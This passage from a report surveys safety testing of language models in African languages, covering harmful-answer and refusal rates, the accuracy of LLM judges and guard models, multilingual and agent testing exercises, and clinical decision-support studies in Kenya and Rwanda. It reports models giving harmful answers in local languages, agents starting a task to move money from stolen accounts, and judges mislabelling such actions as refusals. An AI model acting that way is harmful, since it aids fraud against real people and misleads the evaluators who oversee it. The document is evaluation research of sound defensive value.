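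It may even be possible to create realistic test scenarios with local reviewers instead of local authors. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used xAI's Grok 3 to write scenarios for particular African countries and had native speakers check them. The reviewers rated about 99% or more of the scenarios plausible for nine of the ten languages, but only 85% for Wolof. This method produces realistic material quickly and spares people from writing disturbing requests. But approving a scenario doesn't establish whether a more important one is missing, so the method could still overlook harms that a local writer would think of first.

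Lemofouet and colleagues also conclude that translated English tests miss harms rooted in local culture. They cite a 2025 study by Isa Inuwa-Dutse in which one of OpenAI's open-weight models, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A test of only harmful requests could miss this error, because someone might ask about such a product in good faith.

### Newer models

Newer models generally handle harmful requests in African languages better than older ones. The harmful-answer rate fell from 38.1% for GPT-3.5 to 23.5% for GPT-4o and 9.3% for GPT-5.2, while deflections fell from 44.1% to 15.8% and then 7.6%. Grok-4.3 gives about a third as many harmful answers as Grok-3. Google's open-weight Gemma models are an exception. Gemma 4 refuses 68.8% of harmful requests, compared with 75.5% for Gemma 3, and deflects more.

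Large differences also remain between models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, gave harmful answers to 32.6% of the requests in African languages, compared with 7.5% for the larger Claude Opus 4.8. In English the rates were much closer, at 13.9% and 10.9%. A company that builds a Hausa service on a small model to save money could therefore get much weaker safeguards than the English results suggest.

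Even GPT-5.2 failed to refuse 43% of the locally written Amharic requests, giving harmful answers to 11.9% and deflecting 31.2%. It failed to refuse 17% of the same requests in English. The team had used GPT-5.2 to filter out the easy requests, so these rates do not show how often it would help with an ordinary harmful request. But the filter applied equally to both languages, so the difference between them is still informative.

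AfriGuard, from October 2026, tests more recent models and covers ten African languages, including Oromo, Twi and Wolof. It scores how well a model handles both harmful and harmless requests, so its results are not refusal rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Gemma 4 scored 68.5 and 87.5. Another OpenAI model graded the responses, which could have favoured GPT-5.6 Luna. Still, the results suggest that the gap with English is now small for at least one recent model but still large for open-weight models.

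None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026. Official tests are even more out of date. The Network's joint exercise that included Swahili, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covered only Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The latest models may have closed most of the gap, but nobody can tell whether they have from earlier models' results, particularly since Gemma 4 did worse than Gemma 3.

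### What happens to deflections as comprehension improves

As models get better at African languages, they will deflect less. The effect on safety depends on how they respond to the requests they start to understand. If the 16 models in TukaBench refused every request they now deflect, their average harmful-answer rate in African languages would stay at 17.2%. It would rise to 37.3% if they fulfilled all of those requests, and to 21.5% if they fulfilled them at the same rate as the requests they don't deflect.

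Successive models from the same developer show what has happened so far. These are the results for locally written Amharic requests, which models deflect most:

| Model | Deflected | Refused | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 38.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.2% | 56.9% | 11.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.1% | 36.7% | 13.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 27.4% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Deflections fell in both families and refusals rose by about 18 percentage points. Harmful answers fell for OpenAI's models but rose from 13.1% to 18.4% for xAI's, an increase small enough that chance may explain part of it. Over the same period, Grok's harmful-answer rate for the same requests in English fell from 38.5% to 23.6%, so xAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards. Better comprehension of Amharic may have exposed weaknesses that were previously hidden because Grok misunderstood the requests.

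The Yoruba results also show that both outcomes are possible. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 6%. GPT-4o Mini understood 72% and gave harmful answers to 41%, with almost no refusals. The comprehension scores are imperfect. GPT-4o Mini was rated as understanding only half of the English requests, and it refused 47%, so the raters may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. But the difference in harmful answers is too large for such scoring errors to explain.

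Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that safety-trained models represent refusal in a similar way across languages. If so, improving a model's Amharic could help its English refusal training carry over to Amharic. Other studies in the review found that safety training helps mainly in languages with plenty of training text, and that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when the new text is harmless. African groups that adapt open-weight models to their own languages would therefore need to repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the models might no longer refuse reliably. Researchers have done little work on how safeguards carry over to African languages, so it is unclear whether training a model further in these languages will strengthen or weaken its refusals overall.

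Developers can make models more likely to refuse harmful requests in African languages by training them on examples of such requests and suitable refusals. Azime and colleagues did this with two small open-weight models. One model's safety score in African languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9 and the other's from 50.3 to 68.7. Both also improved in English, and proper refusals replaced deflections. Training the models to classify each request as well helped one model but lowered the other's score to 38.5. The test requests came from the same process as the training data, so the gains may be smaller on requests that people write themselves.

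The developer of a proprietary model has to do this training or allow others to do it. The AfriGuard data are public, so a developer would not have to collect examples first.

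## Whether the tools that check models work in African languages

Large safety tests often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a person. Companies also use guard models, which screen requests or answers against a safety policy. Both tools have to work in the language they are checking. If a judge misreads a harmful answer in Yoruba, it can record the answer as a refusal, and the developer won't know there is a problem to fix.

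### How often LLM judges agree with native speakers

TukaBench's results depend on labels from GPT-4.1, so Akinode and colleagues compared its labels with the majority label from three native speakers per language, who had labelled 1,500 of the answers. They tested two newer judges in the same way. The table gives each judge's agreement with the majority.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
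|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| All six | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

GPT-4.1 disagreed with the majority on about a fifth of the Swahili answers and more than two fifths of the Amharic ones. These figures cover the clearer cases, because the team left out 85 answers that the three speakers each labelled differently. The newer judges did better on average but worse in Swahili.

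Errors of this size can easily hide or reverse a difference of a few points between two models. Suppose each model answers 1,000 harmful requests in Igbo, and the first gives 100 harmful answers while the second gives 130, a difference of 3 percentage points. The judge flags 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 160 answers from the first model (70 correctly and 90 wrongly) and 178 from the second (91 correctly and 87 wrongly), which shrinks the gap to 1.8 points. Now suppose the second model writes clearer Igbo, so the judge wrongly flags only 7% of its harmless answers. The judge then flags 152 of the second model's answers, fewer than the first model's 160, so the second model appears safer even though it gives more harmful answers.

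This worry is realistic because GPT-4.1's accuracy depended on which model it was grading. In Igbo, it agreed with native speakers on 44.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 72.3% of GPT-5.2's.

GPT-4.1 also seems to have been too generous. These are the average results for the five models whose answers the native speakers labelled:

| Label | GPT-4.1, all harmful requests | Native speakers, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
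| Harmful | 18.4% | 32.7% |
| Refused | 65.9% | 34.9% |
| Deflected | 15.8% | 32.3% |

The columns cover different requests, and the 50 in the sample may have been harder than average, although Akinode and colleagues describe the sample as representative. But difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Models refused the locally written requests least often, and even on those, GPT-4.1 classified 56.1% of answers from four of these models as refusals. Native speakers classified only 30.5% of the same four models' answers in their sample as refusals. TukaBench's published harmful-answer rates for African languages are therefore probably too low.

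The ranking of the models also differed between the two sets of labels. GPT-4.1 labelled 31.5% of Grok-3's answers harmful and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. Native speakers reversed that order, labelling 40.7% of Grok-3's answers harmful and 47.0% of GPT-4o's, though with 300 answers per model this second difference could be due to chance.

### Why other checks found higher agreement

Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for AfriGuard and asked people to review its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The reviewers accepted between 87% and 96% of the labels, depending on the language and the type of label. However, they saw each label before judging it, and people are more likely to accept a plausible label than to choose it independently, so these figures are not comparable with TukaBench's. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a newer model and may be a better judge.

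A narrower task can also be easier to grade. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge compared models' answers in English and Swahili to see whether they meant the same thing. It agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time. In one disagreement about age, the English answer described people as "still learning", while the Swahili one called their behaviour *utoto*, or childishness. The judge rated the two as similar, but the speaker found the Swahili harsher. The 95% figure comes from a single speaker of one of Africa's better-resourced languages, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge would work in Igbo or Amharic.

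Some judges fail to grade harmful material at all, because their own safeguards block it. Azime and colleagues tested three possible judges and retried each blocked judgement up to three times. The table shows how often each one still failed on harmful requests.

| Judge | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

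Gemini 3.8 Flash had seven times as many judgements blocked in African languages as in English, but none were blocked on harmless requests in either. A tester who dropped the blocked cases would therefore remove more harmful requests from the Hausa test than from the English one, making the Hausa test milder.

Testers can also use a refusal detector, a small program that decides only whether an answer is a refusal. An existing multilingual detector scored below 70 out of 100 on AfriGuard's answers, partly because it reads only the first 512 tokens. Azime and colleagues trained a replacement that scored above 90 in both English and African languages.

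### What UbuntuGuard found about guard models

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Chichewa, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They started with questions from a Google-led project involving 155 experts from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.

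The experts wrote the questions, and GPT-5 wrote five to eight safety rules for each one, such as how a chatbot should handle a Nigerian health rumour. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate translated everything, and an automatic filter removed translations that scored poorly for quality. In each of four languages, one native speaker checked 20 examples.

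The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall both when a model misses violations and when it raises false alarms. This selection includes the best and worst performers:

| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African conversation | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
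| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion weights | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

A model that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if half of them broke the rules. Six of the 15 models scored lower than that when everything was in an African language. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored almost the same in English but 26 points apart in African languages, so someone choosing a guard model for a Zulu service can't safely rely on English scores or larger size.

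Llama Guard and NeMoGuard did poorly even in English. They have fixed safety categories and cannot apply new rules, so part of their low scores comes from a mismatch with the test.

Eleven of the 15 models scored higher when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language, so a company could improve many of these systems by not translating its policy. But the translated rules scored much lower for quality than the translated conversations, averaging 42.6 out of 100 in Igbo before filtering. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded pairs that scored 70 or below, which left only 98 of 388 Igbo examples. Faulty translation could still explain some of the remaining drop.

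### What AfriGuard found, and what retraining gained

AfriGuard covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 2,000 requests in each. Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and the requests, and three native speakers of each language labelled every request as safe or unsafe. Each scenario has two safe and two unsafe requests. One scenario concerns fraudsters who impersonate aid agencies in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A safe request asks how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one asks for a fake appeal in the name of the United Nations refugee agency. A guard model that relies only on words such as "refugee" or "donation" will get one of them wrong.

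Azime and colleagues tested how well guard models sort safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1 or lower, and random guessing would score about 50 because half the requests are unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, which leaves users exposed to harm. Most of the others wrongly flagged harmless requests, which would cut people off from ordinary help.

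AfriqueQwen, a general-purpose model trained further on African languages, scored 90.6, the highest of any open-weight model. Guard models can therefore do this task badly even when a model that is better at the languages does it well.

All the models did worse at assigning requests to AfriGuard's ten categories of harm. The best averaged 54 out of 100 in African languages, and no dedicated guard model averaged more than 33. Scores were lowest for "ethical and moral risk", a category that Azime and colleagues took from the African agenda by Segun and colleagues. The category's boundaries are unclear, since it covers manipulation and deception that may not be illegal and could easily overlap with fraud or political manipulation. The native speakers agreed closely on the categories, but only after the organisers asked groups with low agreement to review their labels. The low scores may partly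 reflect vague definitions as well as the models' weakness on African concerns.

Retraining helped considerably. Azime and colleagues trained a guard model with 270 million weights on AfriGuard and an English set covering 40 countries. In African languages, it performed about as well as ShieldGemma, a Google guard model more than 30 times its size. The smaller model takes up about half a gigabyte, so it could run on an ordinary laptop. They also trained two small general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests. One of these, Tiny Aya Earth, got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages, and its score rose from 75.5 to 86.8.

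UbuntuGuard also includes training data, but Abdullahi and colleagues tested existing models and left retraining to later work. None of those models had learned from African-language examples of rules and conversations. AfriGuard's results suggest that this lack of examples causes much of the problem and that developers could fix much of it cheaply. The gains may be smaller on messages from real users, as with the refusal training.

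### The Network's test in ten languages

The Network's second joint exercise, in which Kenya took part, compared human and machine grading across ten languages, including Swahili (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The participants produced more than 6,000 translated requests in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model graded the answers from Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Each participating country then had people review the answers in the languages they knew.

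On average across languages, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Scores were slightly lower in most languages than in English.

In Swahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points. Safeguards against jailbreaking were especially weak, and for at least one model only about half of the answers were acceptable. Swahili answers also contained more invented or meaningless text than answers in better-resourced languages. Sometimes a model gave a warning in Swahili and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway.

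Across the exercise, the judge and human graders disagreed most often over answers that paired a warning with harmful content. In one example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail amounted to help.

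Speakers also caught faults in the test itself. An English request to "forge" handwriting became a harmless-sounding request to "copy" it in Malay. A model that agreed to the Malay version would look less safe than it was. Swahili translations could contain the same kind of error, and an automatic judge given only the translated request would have no original to compare it with.

The judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also singles out Telugu and Farsi as languages where human review exposed errors. The low Swahili figure is hard to reconcile with TukaBench, where GPT-4.1 disagreed with native speakers on a fifth of Swahili answers.

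One reason is that TukaBench's judge had three labels, and confusing a refusal with a deflection counted as an error. Another possible reason is that the judge's labels influenced the human graders. After feedback from this exercise, the organisers moved those labels off the main grading sheet for the next one. But influence can't be the whole explanation, because graders in other languages often overruled the judge.

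### The Network's test of AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Swahili. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged everything the agents did, as well as the final result.

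Human graders passed between 33% and 57% of one agent's runs, depending on the language, and between 14% and 35% of the other's. Agents often failed harmless tasks because they used a tool incorrectly, and some tools broke when the organisers translated their code, so a failure did not always mean that the agent had done something dangerous. There were so few tasks that a difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks.

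The judges disagreed with people much more often than in the second exercise, on 15% to 36% of tasks for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili for most kinds of task, although Swahili had earlier been among the languages with the least. The tasks, the judges and the grading procedure all changed between the exercises, so it is impossible to tell which was responsible.

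In most languages, the judges were more lenient than human graders. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Human graders recognised this as a crime, but the judges classified it as a harmless request. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still labelled the response an outright refusal.

An attentive English speaker who knew nothing about Kenya could catch these mistakes in an English transcript, but only someone who reads Swahili can catch them in a Swahili one. Kenya's staff did this work, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the second exercise's evaluation. If the developers released new versions, Kenya could test the open-weight models again with its own resources, but it had no guarantee of the Network's help.

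### What developers disclose about languages

Developers' own descriptions of their models offer little help to someone choosing one for a Swahili service. Seah and colleagues list what the developers of the four models in the agent exercise say about languages:

| Role in the exercise | Type of model | Languages the developer names |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Larger, proprietary | None; described only as multilingual |
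| Agent | Smaller, open-weight | English, French and Hindi, among the languages tested |
| Judge | Larger, proprietary | None; described only as multilingual |
| Judge | Smaller, open-weight | English only |

None of the developers mentioned Swahili by name, and the organisers graded tasks in nine languages with a judge whose developer supports only English. Calling a model "multilingual" doesn't show that anyone tested its safeguards in a particular language. Its developer could have checked how well it translates Swahili but not whether it refuses to help with fraud in Swahili.

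Vij and colleagues recommend that developers test safeguards with material written in local languages, particularly the languages they officially support. A focus on supported languages would still miss much African use, because people also use models in languages that developers don't list. It would be better to start with the countries where a model has many users. Vij and colleagues also suggest testing for the countries where developers deploy their models.

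Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document published alongside a model. A hospital or regulator in Kenya would need the card to include separate harmful-answer and deflection rates for Swahili, along with who graded the answers and how often native speakers agreed with any LLM judge.

### What native-speaker grading costs

Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers $0.20 per label, so having three speakers check each of 1,500 answers cost about $900. TukaBench's main results use 543 harmful requests in each language. At the same rate, a developer could have three people grade one model's answers in all six languages for about $1,950. Having people instead of GPT-4.1 grade all 16 models would cost about $31,000. These sums exclude recruitment, training and supervision. They are small for a company that trains frontier models, but testing every new release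 would soon become expensive for an African research group.

A cheaper method is to have a judge grade every answer and people check a sample. If about 30% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 50 gives a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, and a sample of 250 gives about 6. Samples of these sizes can reveal that a judge is badly wrong in Amharic, but they can't establish that one model is 3 points safer than another. Measuring the difference between two models to within 3 points would take about 1,800 answers from each model in each language, if each model answered a separate random set of requests. That is more than three times as many requests as TukaBench has, so even perfect graders could not settle many of the close comparisons.

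Testers can save money by having people review the cases a judge is most likely to get wrong. Vij and colleagues suggest that software flag borderline answers for human review, and answers that start with a warning would be obvious ones to flag. People should also check some of the answers that the judge calls refusals, since GPT-4.1 seems to have labelled far too many answers that way.

This work requires people who speak the languages, as well as money. Abdullahi and colleagues relied on four volunteers and had no native speaker to check their other languages. AfriGuard needed 30 paid graders and ten language coordinators, whom the team recruited through an African AI community. Graders also have to read requests about violence and sexual abuse, so the AfriGuard team gave them training, breaks and access to support.

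A developer anywhere can hire speakers of African languages as graders, so it can catch most of what the automatic tools miss without an African institution. An institution matters more for deciding which languages to test next and for repeating tests that developers have no interest in paying for.

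## Studies of AI systems in African clinics

Health workers in several African countries already use language models in their work, so researchers can study patient outcomes as well as models' answers to test questions. The largest programmes are recent. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*. GeekWire reports that the tools will help staff with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and give them medical information in local languages.

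allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed Horizon 1000 first among the Gates Foundation's projects in Rwanda when Gates visited in July 2026. It is unclear how many clinics have the tools so far, or what safety tests a tool must pass before a clinic uses it. Another programme started in Nigeria, which has about 30% of the world's maternal deaths. *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026) describes a four-year, $25 million partnership with the telecoms company MTN that aims to reach 500,000 women by 2030.

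### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best-studied system is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients without a doctor. In the first version, from February 2024, an officer clicked a button to get a language model's comments on a visit. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough notes to judge.

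In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about one in 3,000, so luck doesn't explain Penda's result. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, or the tool had changed between the two reviews.

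In the same review, the tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of encounters and it invented content in only 3.4%, mostly by misreading abbreviations or drug names, so a narrower test could easily have missed the problem. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the officer's final notes. In 118 encounters, however, a risk in the officer's own initial notes was completely gone by the end. By this count the tool removed more risks than it added, but the count gives minor and fatal risks equal weight.

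Penda then rebuilt AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o so that it reads the notes of every visit as the officer types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

Early in 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

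| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period | Visits needed to avoid one error, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The treatment error rates are high partly because a missing follow-up plan or poor patient education could count as an error.

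The tool barely improved diagnosis and treatment at first, because clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. After the first month, Penda's managers coached them, chose respected colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they ranked. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it.

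OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes and employs seven of the 18 authors. The physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. They also saw notes instead of patients, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

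### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

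Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread so unevenly across the clinics that the raw comparison partly compares one neighbourhood with another. In Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

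The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which made a small effect harder to detect. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients, so the trial cannot rule out rare harm.

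Officers with the tool wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. They prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as their colleagues, but spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case from after the trial. A Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and put the child on medication.

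The trial also suggests that better advice did not clearly improve patients' health because officers often did not follow it fully. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe or mostly safe and 4.2% unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, and a more accurate model would do little to change this.

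The earlier figures of 16% and 13% had spread widely by the time the trial appeared. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that *Time* covered them and that development organisations took notice. The figures describe errors in notes at a city chain with electronic records and regular staff audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might gain more because they have more errors to prevent. These clinics might also gain less, since many have no electronic records for the tool to read.

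### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Community health workers have much less training than clinical officers and often work in villages, so they could benefit more from advice. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases. Five models and Rwandan doctors and nurses answered the 5,609 usable questions. Experts then scored a sample of 506 sets of answers on 11 measures, including safety-related ones such as whether an answer left out important information.

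In English, all five models scored higher than the doctors and nurses, and Gemini 2 beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. On the 105 questions that the experts scored entirely in Kinyarwanda, four models scored only 0.15 points lower on average and still beat the clinicians. The fifth model, Meditron, was built for medicine but produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. A short test in that language would have prevented a ministry from making the serious mistake of choosing Meditron for its medical training.

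The models' answers in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a cent each, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's and $3.80 for a nurse's, though Rutunda and colleagues think they paid the clinicians more than the usual rate.

No patient received any of this advice, and the set-up favoured the models in several ways. The experts seem to have preferred long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. The health workers had a day's training in how to describe a case fully, and nurses rejected 21% of their questions, for example for being incomplete or inaudible. Linguists then corrected the automatic transcripts. A health worker on a bad phone line would have none of this help, and a model might answer their question less well.

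*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* reports a similar result for health workers in Nigeria who used ChatGPT to help reply to patients. Reviewers found these replies more accurate, empathetic and trustworthy than those the workers wrote alone. This study also measured the quality of the replies, not what happened to patients.

Another resource, AfriMed-QA, tests African medicine but not African languages. Rutunda and colleagues describe it as the first large set of African medical multiple-choice questions in English. Models performed differently on it than on questions based on American medical exams, probably in part because diseases, symptoms and facilities differ. African doctors also learn from Western textbooks, but Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that doctors adapt to local conditions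 as they practise, while a model may not do so unless someone deliberately trains and tests it for those conditions.

### How "antibiotics" became "insecticide"

The United Nations panel's report includes the most quoted African example of a dangerous medical error. According to *The United Nations' first scientific report on AI*, a summary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, machine translation into Tigrinya turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. All three errors appear in the study by Nigatu and colleagues described at the start, which is almost certainly their source.

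The system was Google Translate, translating from English into Tigrinya. Nigatu and colleagues presented the results in November 2025, and at least the part of the study that used Llama 4 dates from that year, because Meta released the model in April 2025. They paraphrased the sentence about intravenous antibiotics from a discharge note from the Boston hospital, so it is wrong to retell the example as something that happened to a patient in Ethiopia or Eritrea. The same mistake appeared in the translation of a World Health Organization text about sexually transmitted infections.

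Other errors in the study were as bad. An Amharic translation left out the word "amoxicillin" but kept the dose, so the patient would not know which drug to take. Another turned an aim to "wean down this medication" into an aim to cut off breasts. A warning to call the doctor after gaining five pounds became a warning about five kilograms, more than twice as much.

Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways a clinic could improve the translations without Google's help: having Llama 4 simplify the English first, and translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Each method fixed some errors, but the simplified text sometimes contained new details, and "antibiotics" was translated as "insecticide" every time. In an earlier trial run, only 6% of translations into Arabic were inadequate, so a developer that checked Arabic and assumed related languages would have similar results would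 have missed the danger. Nigatu and colleagues recommend adding dictionaries of medical terms to the training data, and one in Tigrinya would be a cheap place to start.

### How staffing and power change the cost of an error

According to figures that Ireri and colleagues cite, Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. These conditions affect whether anyone notices a model's mistake and whether it can still be corrected, though they don't make the model wrong more often.

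The tool might suggest malaria treatment at home for a feverish two-year-old who is breathing fast and actually has pneumonia. If a doctor is on hand, she can count the child's breaths, suspect pneumonia and start the right antibiotic after a delay of a few minutes. A nurse working alone, with a long queue and nobody to ask, may accept the suggestion. The child then comes back two days later needing oxygen from a machine that does not work during power cuts, and the nearest hospital may be hours away.

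An example with invented numbers shows how these differences multiply. Suppose the tool makes this mistake 100 times in each kind of clinic. The doctor catches 90 of the mistakes and the nurse catches 40, which is close to the percentage of harmful recommendations that stayed out of the final notes at Penda. Ten children go home from the doctor's clinic with the wrong treatment, and 60 from the nurse's. If one in 20 of them dies where oxygen is available and one in ten where it is not, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 in the doctor's clinic, which has oxygen, and six, or twelve times as many, in the nurse's, which does not.

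A power cut can also stop the tool from responding. If no alert appears, a clinician may think the tool found no problem when it never responded. Penda's green tick helps, because its absence shows that no response has arrived. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on a tool for years may lose some of their own skill, which would matter most in a clinic where the tool often stops working.

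But the shortage of staff also makes good advice more valuable. The nurse might have missed the pneumonia without any tool, so it is fair to compare the tool with a nurse working alone, not with a doctor. Gates made a version of this argument at a conference in Rwanda in July 2026, where he said that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries had benefited would deepen health inequalities (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). If the present tools help, patients would die while clinics waited for a perfect one. However, the only large trial found no clear benefit to patients, and it took place in clinics with better records and supervision than most. Early use is easier to defend where a programme introduces the tool in some clinics before others and compares the results, as Penda did with its clinicians.

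The United Nations panel finds that health AI has brought measurable benefits where clinics, referrals and follow-up care already worked and translation was reliable. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network made sure patients got treatment. Mateen, in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, similarly argues that African health AI depends as much on basic infrastructure as on ambitious investment. A programme might therefore save more lives by buying batteries and paying for referrals than by switching to a better model.

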